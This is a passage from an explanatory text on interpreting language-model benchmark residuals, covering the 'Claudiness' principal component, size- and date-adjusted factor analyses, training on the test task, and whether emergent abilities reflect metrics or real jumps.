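| The Agent Company | Carry out office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
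| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

Epoch named this component "Claudiness". A model scores high on it if it is better at long, practical computer tasks than its general ability would predict, but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The author showed the weights to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

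GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini are both at the low end of the component, although Ho and colleagues estimate their abilities at 2.65 and 1.66 respectively, so the component is not just another measure of how strong a model is.

Ho and colleagues' residuals and the PCA draw on nearly the same data, and Claude is unusual by both methods. The residuals contrast it with Gemini, whereas the second component contrasts it with OpenAI's models, so a researcher choosing a contrasting model to study alongside Claude would pick a different company depending on the method. Neither SWE-bench Verified nor GeoBench is among the seven benchmarks in the table.

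It is unclear how reliable the second component is. Epoch AI compared its size with that of components from random tables of the same shape, a method called parallel analysis, and found it only borderline significant. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have exaggerated it. If the models most similar to one Claude are other Claudes, borrowing their scores makes the family look more uniform than it is. However, the analysis contained no information about who made each model, and five Claudes still ranked highest on the component.

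Epoch also uses Claudiness to consider why one number predicts performance on so many tasks. A single underlying ability may govern performance on all of them, which Epoch calls the "deep" possibility. Or the abilities may be separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once, which it calls the "contingent" possibility. Either would produce a dominant first component. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps, and its models have not been exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch counts this as a little evidence for the contingent possibility.

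Whether a residual is likely to reveal a mechanism depends on whether a single ability drives performance on all the benchmarks. If it does, most residuals are probably noise or flaws in the benchmarks. If abilities are separate, a large residual is more likely to reflect something that one network has learned and others have not.

### Factors and model size

Neither the ECI nor the PCA adjusts for model size, so their measures of general capability could largely reflect size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The scores came from 19 multiple-choice tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

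Kearns first predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters n:

predicted score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

This is the ECI's S-curve with two changes. The logarithm of model size replaces ability, and the curve starts at c, the score from random guessing, instead of at zero. Size was a very uneven baseline. It explained 52% of the variance on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on Web of Lies, in which the model must work out whether someone is telling the truth.

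Kearns then subtracted these predictions from the scores. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for the residuals. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but a model that does well for its size on one task still tends to do well for its size on others. Something else improves many scores at once, and better training data or methods are obvious candidates.

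Kearns also compared PCA with factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human abilities. PCA describes all the variation in the scores, including noise and the quirks of individual tests. Factor analysis separates the variation that tests share from the variation that belongs to one test:

score = loadings × factors + specific part

In factor analysis, the factors are a few hidden abilities, and a loading is how strongly a factor affects a test. In principle, a lucky result on one test goes into the part of the score specific to that test, whereas PCA has no separate term for it.

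An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Model size predicted scores on this factor moderately well, with an R² of 0.47. Kearns's own factor analysis converts the original scores to log odds, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale, and lets model size influence the factors. With these changes, no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

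Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was standing in for size, but the conversion to log odds seems to have broken up that factor, with little contribution from the adjustment for size. Another model in the thesis uses log odds without size, and its three largest factors have almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did lower the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743, although several other measures of fit became slightly worse. A researcher who finds different outliers after adjusting for size should therefore check whether the adjustment or another step made at the same time caused the change.

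The thesis gives little reason to prefer either method's predictions. Kearns hid each task in turn, fitted both methods to the remaining 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the top 20%. Kearns's factor model had an average squared error of 1.16 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.47 for PCA, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

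Another analysis of the same leaderboard uses answers to individual questions, which allows a finer division of the residual. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible factor structures on more than 4,000 models. One of them, called a bifactor structure, has a general factor g and a separate factor f for each benchmark:

answer = λ_g × g + λ_f × f + error

It had the smallest average error of the six on answers not used in the fitting. The benchmark factor f captures strengths that show up across many questions in one benchmark, while the error term captures unexpected results on single questions. The ECI can't separate the two because it uses only the total score on each benchmark. An unusual value of f is the more promising lead for finding a mechanism, though it could also reflect practice on that benchmark's format.

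Hardy and colleagues found that model size is a more dependable baseline for general ability than for raw benchmark scores. They measured how consistent the effect of size was across architectures, contributors and other groupings, on a scale where 1 means fully consistent. Consistency was 0.97 for the general ability factor and 0.53 for raw scores. They also warn that many of the leaderboard's entries are modified copies of a few base models, so they are not independent cases.

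### Release date

Companies mostly don't publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date as the baseline instead. The data came from a commercial leaderboard, Artificial Analysis, in July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark,

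score = β₀ + β₁ × (release date) + r

and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals r. Before the adjustment, the first of three factors held 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' values on it. After the adjustment, its share was 59.6%.

The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points instead of 14.9. Date probably accounts for part of the general factor, but these data can't show how much.

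The remaining pattern resembles Claudiness in some ways. One of the three date-adjusted factors combines tests of practical, multi-step work, such as Terminal-Bench, which has models complete tasks at a command line. Another combines tests of scientific knowledge and instruction following, and the third depends mainly on a set of hard physics problems. Epoch used older models and mostly different benchmarks, and also found practical computer tasks and very hard technical problems at opposite ends of Claudiness. But the date-adjusted factors are strongly correlated with one another, and parallel analysis supports keeping only one of them.

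The extra factors still have some predictive value, though most of these models' scores depend little on what a single general score misses. Zhu left out each of four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the others. A plain average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

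Zhu points out that release date is a proxy for everything that comes with newer models, including better data and training methods, so removing its effect also removes real progress. Epoch AI similarly warns that benchmarks look more correlated in a dataset that covers a long period, because models released years apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test.

Each baseline leaves a different kind of model looking unusual.

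| Baseline | What it removes | Which models can still be outliers |
|---|---|---|
| General capability score | Overall ability, whatever its source | Models with an uneven set of skills |
| Model size | The usual benefit of more parameters | Models that are good or bad for their size |
| Release date | The usual improvement over time | Models ahead of or behind their time |
| General score plus Claudiness | Overall ability and one common pattern of specialisation | Models with some other pattern of skills |

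If an old, large model and a new, small one have exactly the same scores, neither is more unusual than the other relative to a general capability score, even though the new model may do surprisingly well for its size and the old one for its date. A mechanism that improves every skill would not make a model stand out against this baseline, because it would raise the baseline along with the scores.

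### Three models under two baselines

In an invented example, models P, Q and R take a coding test, and any residual larger than 10 points counts as deviant. The first baseline uses only general capability, and the second also uses the developer. In earlier results from many other models, those from P's developer scored 12 points higher on coding than general capability predicts, and those from the developer of Q and R scored 12 points lower.

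| Model | Score | First prediction | First residual | Second prediction | Second residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 72 | 60 | +12 | 72 | 0 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 0 | 58 | +12 |
| R | 68 | 80 | −12 | 68 | 0 |

Only P and R are deviant under the first baseline, and only Q is deviant under the second. If both baselines are reasonable, none of the three is a robust deviant case.

P is still worth studying. A researcher who wants to know what P's developer does differently should use the first baseline, because the second already accounts for that difference. Knowing who developed P lets us predict its score but doesn't explain how P writes code. A researcher who already understands the developer's usual methods would learn more from Q, which does far better than its developer's other models.

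The 12-point corrections have to come from other models. A least-squares fit to these three scores alone, with a correction of equal size in both directions, would give 8 points instead of 12. The residuals would then be +4 for P, +8 for Q and −4 for R, and there would be no outliers. With so few scores, a flexible baseline can easily fit the cases it is supposed to identify as outliers.

### Checking a residual

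Before anyone spends months taking a model apart, three inexpensive checks can rule out some dull explanations.

If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that scores 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3 percentage points. A residual of 12 points is nearly four times as large, so sampling error is unlikely to be the cause.

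A 12-point residual from the ECI may still be ordinary for that baseline. Ho and colleagues cross-validated their formula by fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which means a typical miss of about 10 points. A sampling error of 3 points would account for only about a tenth of that squared error. The 12-point residual would therefore probably appear again on new questions of the same kind, but residuals of that size are too common to make a model unusual.

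If 1,000 residuals follow a normal distribution, about 2.7 will lie more than three standard deviations from zero by chance. The real number may be higher, because benchmark residuals need not be normal. Ho and colleagues ran several normality tests on their residuals, and the results disagreed. A good safeguard is to look for the same effect in results that weren't used to choose the case. For example, a model that is unusually good at coding should also score higher than predicted on a new coding benchmark.

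An unusual result can pull the baseline towards itself, and refitting the baseline without that result shows by how much. Suppose a model scores 60% on three benchmarks and 80% on a fourth, all equally difficult, and the baseline is its average score. The prediction is then 65%, which leaves a residual of +15 points for the fourth result and −5 for each of the others. Without the fourth result, the prediction falls to 60%, the fourth residual rises to +20, and the others fall to zero. The ECI uses a more complicated calculation, but a model with only four results, the minimum for inclusion, is open to the same distortion. When Ho and colleagues included models with fewer results, more models had surprisingly high or low estimated abilities.

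They also refitted their formula 100 times, leaving out some of the benchmarks at random. The median estimate of the best models' yearly improvement was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 originally. That supports the overall trend, but the Claude residuals need a more specific test. A researcher could leave out every Claude model, estimate the difficulty and slope of SWE-bench Verified from the remaining models, and estimate each Claude model's ability from other benchmarks. If the Claude models still scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than predicted, they did not create the pattern by distorting the baseline.

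Refitting can also help detect models trained to do well on particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared abilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report with abilities estimated from benchmarks they don't report. The first set gave abilities 0.12 units higher on average, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences about as large. This result is weak evidence against widespread gaming and doesn't rule it out for any one model.

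### From a residual to a mechanism

Epoch AI attributes Claudiness to Anthropic's priorities. This is plausible, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network make Claude better at operating a computer than at research mathematics. To find that mechanism, a researcher would need ablations that lower Claude's scores on computer tasks much more than its scores on mathematics. Epoch AI and Ho et al. worked only with benchmark scores.

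Outsiders can't do this work on Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini, because the developers keep the parameters private. They can prompt these models and read the replies, but they would need the parameters to disable an attention head or record activations. The training data are also private, so an outside researcher can't test Epoch's explanation directly by training two versions of Claude, one with less agentic coding. Anthropic could run both kinds of experiment on Claude.

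The models studied by Kearns and by Hardy and colleagues don't have this obstacle, since anyone can download them. Kearns notes that correlations between scores can't establish what causes them, and suggests intervening on the networks' internals as a next step. A researcher could start with two models that have the same general score but very different residuals on one task, ablate the same components in both, then repeat the test on typical models. Two modified copies of one base model would be especially useful, because their parts correspond almost exactly. The leaderboard has many such near-copies, which complicate statistical analysis but would make this comparison much easier.

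## Models that score higher than their training compute predicts

Developers of downloadable models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, so outsiders can estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The older Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters but trained on only 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The two models perform about equally well, so Llama 3 8B is an outlier when compared with models of its size, but not when compared with models trained with similar compute.

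Many newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same compute. Against a baseline that predicts scores from compute, they are outliers, and a researcher might study one to look for a new mechanism. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) offer a more ordinary explanation, that the newer models were trained more on the kind of task in the tests.

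### Practice and leaked answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for training that gives a language model practice at the kind of task a benchmark contains. The practice helps in the same way that sitting many multiple-choice exams helps a student in the next one, even if its questions are new to them. In contamination, by contrast, the benchmark's own questions and answers end up in the training data. Researchers agree that contamination invalidates a score, but practice is legitimate, and developers often provide it on purpose.

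Some developers train models on text resembling benchmark tests during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were pretrained partly on instruction data, meaning example requests with suitable responses. For StableLM 2, some of the text was rewritten to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 developers tried different data mixtures and compared the results on benchmarks, which can favour text resembling the tests even if nobody adds practice questions.

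Technical reports began to mention such methods in late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore called a model "newer" if it was trained after November 2023. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change their conclusions.

### Giving every model the same practice

They tested 56 base models, which have been through pretraining only, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. To estimate how far newer models were ahead, they fitted

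A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c_e, then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. The error term ε is the part of accuracy that the other terms don't explain.

Next they fine-tuned every model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. After three passes through the data, they tested each model and fitted the formula again.

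Before fine-tuning, newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, both gaps were about half a point and not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose more than ten points from chance level.

The party data in an earlier section showed that a deviant case can become typical when researchers add an unrelated variable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study is less open to that objection because they changed the models themselves. They also ran the experiment in reverse, fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. This reproduced the gap, and fine-tuning both groups further removed it again.

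| Groups compared | MMLU gap before | MMLU gap after | GSM8K gap before | GSM8K gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

*Sizes of gaps in percentage points; "after" means after all models in the row had the same fine-tuning.*

An unlucky choice of fine-tuning settings could have lowered the newer models' scores. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the parameters. The MMLU gap rose from −0.5 to +0.5 points, still far below 7.3.

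They also divided the same models by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mostly on English, and fine-tuning removed that lead too. Someone who looked only at the original scores might have concluded that training on Chinese makes a model better at mathematics.

### The same questions in another format

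The fine-tuning results can't rule out that newer models had memorised some MMLU answers. Changing the question format tests this better. In the usual MMLU format, the prompt lists all four options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers check which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. A model that had memorised the answers should do well in both formats.

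Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on MMLU, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

*Size of the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points. Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column are statistically significant.*

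The newer models score higher only when they choose from a list of answers. Most of their lead on MMLU therefore seems to come from skill at multiple-choice questions, not from broader knowledge or test answers in their training data. A researcher who used cloze scores, where the model isn't shown a list of answers, would not have identified them as outliers.

GSM8K has no such comparison, and calling the training "practice" is harder to defend there. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. The adjustment shows that older models can catch up when given this training, but not how much of their gain was mathematical skill.

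### Practice and sudden abilities

On MMLU, older models score at chance until training compute reaches about 10²² operations, and beyond that they improve quickly. The ability seems to appear suddenly with scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several stages of fine-tuning to see whether the threshold changed.

| Practice examples | Compute at which scores rise above chance | R² of a straight line |
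|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

With 64,000 examples, the threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. A linear fit of accuracy against log compute then explained 95% of the variance. The smallest models still scored near chance, so a threshold remained. Much smaller networks than Pythia 6.9B can do the task after training on examples of it, so a researcher looking for a mechanism that forms only in networks of that size would have been looking for the wrong thing.

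### What the vanished gap leaves open

In a related regression, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the part of the newer models' lead that doesn't come through practice is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% interval for GSM8K therefore runs from about −6 to +6 points. Practice accounts for most of the 19-point lead, but the newer models could still have a real advantage of several points.

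Some gaps also survived on harder benchmarks. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the lead on GPQA and MuSR, but reduced it by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and both remaining leads were significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice questions may have been a poor match, since most had four options and MMLU Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU Pro down to four options, the adjusted gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This only partly supports their explanation, because two-thirds of the gap remained.

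Even a gap of zero would show only that the compute baseline had left out practice, not that the networks work the same way. Two networks can get the same proportion of questions right by different steps, and θ is an average over many models, so one unusual model could go unnoticed. The fine-tuning also changed every network before the second test. If a newer model had an unusual way of choosing answers, the older models may have caught up by learning a different one.

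Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not look inside the networks. The format experiment suggests that someone who looked inside a newer model because of its high MMLU score would have found components that compare the listed options and connect the chosen one to its letter. Ablating those components should lower the multiple-choice score a lot and the cloze score very little. If the cloze score fell just as much, the components would be doing something more general.

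That result would help explain how models answer multiple-choice questions, and it would probably apply to ordinary models that have had the same practice. It would disappoint anyone hoping to learn why newer models know more, since the cloze evidence suggests that they hardly do. A newer model would also be hard to study because it differs from older ones in many ways at once. It would be better to compare an older model before and after fine-tuning, since the two copies differ only in the extra training.

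### Later tests of the adjustment

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well pairs of benchmarks agree. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had looked like an outlier with an average τ of 0.23, but fine-tuning raised its average to 0.74.

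The result also affects the general capability scores in the previous section. In a principal component analysis of the 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning raised the first component's share of the variance from 70% to 86% and cut the second component's share from 13% to 7%. Some of what looks like specialisation may therefore come from models having had uneven practice at different tests. This doesn't establish whether the same is true of Claudiness, because Zhang and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice tests and no long computer tasks. They had also dropped six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, for instance where more than a fifth of the models didn't improve, so the reported agreement is probably slightly too high.

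Fine-tuning could have created the agreement by making the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked base models before any fine-tuning by how well they predicted new text. Those rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78), which suggests that fine-tuning revealed differences that were already there.

A more serious problem is that the adjusted score, and hence the residual, can depend heavily on which fine-tuning data the researcher picks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset.

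Their alternative needs only one solved example. They train the model on that example with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to rewarded answers. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and further training rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. On MATH500, the choice of example changed accuracy by less than one point.

Wang and Heckel applied this adjustment to models that other groups had trained specially for mathematical reasoning. In the published scores, specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average, but this lead almost vanished after the adjustment. For a Llama model, the base version's MATH500 score rose from 0.6% to 40.5% after the adjustment, while a specially trained version's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

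A score of 0.6% clearly understated what the base model could do. But the "before" scores came from other groups' papers, so differences in test settings may explain part of the change, including the specially trained model's drop. The adjustment is also a form of mathematics training, so it may have made the models better at mathematics. It did not just adapt them to particular questions, because Wang and Heckel found almost the same accuracy on questions held out from the adjustment.

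The adjustment is harder to apply to the leading models because, as Zhang and colleagues note, some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult.

### Data quality, distillation and retrieval

Better training data is the most obvious alternative explanation for high scores at equal compute, but it overlaps with practice on test-like material. DCLM-Baseline, the top dataset in a competition called DataComp-LM, came from filtering text with a popular instruction dataset as the reference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that "higher quality" datasets may do well largely because they contain more material like the tests. Training identical models on two datasets and then giving both the same fine-tuning would check this directly. Any remaining gap in scores would be better evidence that the data had improved something other than test practice.

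Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, can also raise scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was the main exception in Wang and Heckel's results, keeping its lead after the adjustment. They take this as a sign that a strong teacher can pass on lasting reasoning ability. But the models they compared differ in both training method and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

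*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) compares distilled students with an ordinarily pretrained model. In one comparison, the teacher was much weaker than the ordinary model, scoring 47.3% against 62.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. Its student did worse than the ordinary model on ten of fifteen benchmarks and better on the other five, but both models scored close to chance on four of those five. Distillation therefore doesn't always raise scores, though this comparison is weak evidence about strong teachers.

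For a distilled model, 6 × N × D counts the compute used to train the student but not the teacher, so the model may score above the compute baseline partly because the teacher's compute was left out. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they related capability to compute, because the extra compute could distort the relationship.

Improvements to the training method are easier to isolate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) removes them one at a time and compares older and newer network designs at several scales. Together, improvements can save less compute than their separate effects suggest, and the measured rate of progress depends on which algorithm is the reference.

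Sometimes a system scores higher than predicted because of something outside the network, such as access to documents at test time. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look up passages from largely public training datasets while answering questions. On MMLU, this helped about as much as using five times the pretraining compute. When Llama 3.1 8B also used extra computation to process the retrieved passages, it gained 10 points. A compute baseline could flag that system as an outlier, although it has the same parameters as the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

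## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Tasks, like models, can be outliers. On most tasks, performance improves steadily with training compute, so researchers can estimate how well a large model will do from the results of smaller ones. On some tasks, the small models show no improvement, and then a larger one does well. If the jump comes from a mechanism that only large networks contain, such a task would be a good place to look for it.

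### Extrapolating from smaller models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their baseline was an extrapolation from the smaller models' scores. When several models in a row score at chance, the extrapolated score for the next model is also chance. If that model does well, almost all of its score above chance is residual.

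The examples of abilities that appear suddenly come from published results on several model families. In many of these examples, the model saw a few solved problems in its prompt and then had to solve a new one.

| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
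| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

*Scale at which each ability first appeared, according to Wei and colleagues.*

Some of the abilities were techniques for using a model that helped only at large scale. For example, asking LaMDA, a Google model, to write out its intermediate steps helped it with mathematical word problems only once its training reached around 10²³ operations.

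When performance stays flat as models grow, researchers can look for the wrong mechanism. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored well above chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

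Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the scale at which an ability appears, and they did not claim that this scale is fixed. In their examples, the threshold also depends on how size is measured. Chinchilla and Gopher scored above chance on MMLU at the same training compute, but Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters.

### Changing the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Arithmetic tests usually use exact match, which gives no credit unless every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability p¹⁰.

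| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

On a ten-token answer, raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match rate, while a gain half as large, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds 49. Scaling laws predict the loss, which for one token is L = −log p, where p is the accuracy per token. The exact-match rate is therefore e^(−10L), so a loss that falls smoothly can produce a score that stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

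Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets half of all tokens right but has an exact-match rate of 0.001 has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

Real errors are not independent. A model that cannot carry digits will make several mistakes in the same sum and none in an easier one. When errors cluster, the exact-match rate lies between p¹⁰ and p, and rises less steeply than in the table. The calculation shows that a metric can create a jump, but we need the models' outputs to know how much of a particular jump it created. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and his coauthors rescored addition problems, the share of digits the models got right rose gradually with model size.

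Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this when they measured the loss on six of their tasks and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They argued that the improvement did not explain why the scores jump or predict the model size at which they do. They also pointed out that scores jump on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't the issue.

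Exact match is still a sensible metric for anyone who needs the right sum. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not reject such metrics. They argue that an ability isn't unpredictable if another metric makes it predictable. Addition becomes a typical case when the outcome is accuracy per token. Some mechanism in the network must still raise that accuracy from 0.50 to 0.95, but the model size at which exact match rises sharply doesn't show when that mechanism forms.

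### Multiple-choice scores

The exact-match argument doesn't cover MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of multiple-choice scores on twelve benchmarks for models from five families:

1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next.
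2. The researcher rescales the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to 1.
3. The question counts as correct if the correct option has the highest probability.

For each question, they measured how closely each of these quantities followed training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of the probability, used at the first step, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the final step weakened the relationship further.

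Predicting a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions requires predicting the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it gives each of the others 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6. Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, presumably because they learn what a plausible answer looks like, but the amount varies by orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one.

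Continuous metrics, the earlier remedy, don't solve this problem. The Brier score, for example, sums the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest). It changes smoothly, but it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and it tracked compute no better than the rescaled probability did.

This explains why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, but not why they would jump at a certain size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a jump that remained when they used continuous metrics. They took models at intermediate points in training, tested them on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, and compared the results with pretraining loss instead of model size. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer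 and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. They therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. By that definition, a small model could gain an emergent ability through longer training.

Their result counts against the view that every jump comes from a discontinuous metric, but it doesn't establish that the loss level is fixed. Practice on similar questions moved the MMLU threshold to models trained with about 23 times less compute, as the previous section described. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

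### Changing the horizontal axis

Whether scores appear to jump also depends on what researchers plot them against. Wei and colleagues plotted them against training compute and parameter count, with only a few models from each family. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve can look like a step. Adding models from other families fills the gaps, but each family follows its own curve.

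Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing compute with components of benchmark scores. They collected the results of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and the programming test HumanEval. They applied principal component analysis, the method behind Claudiness, to these results. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is close to general capability, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

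For a model with component values S₁, S₂ and S₃, the predicted accuracy on a new task is

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where σ is the S-shaped curve used for the ECI. The β's and α belong to the task and are the same for every family. Compute enters only through the components, which rise roughly in line with its logarithm:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Here θ_f and ν_f take different values for each family f. This line fitted the first component well within most families, with an R² above 0.9. Ruan and colleagues call the result an observational scaling law because it requires no new training runs.

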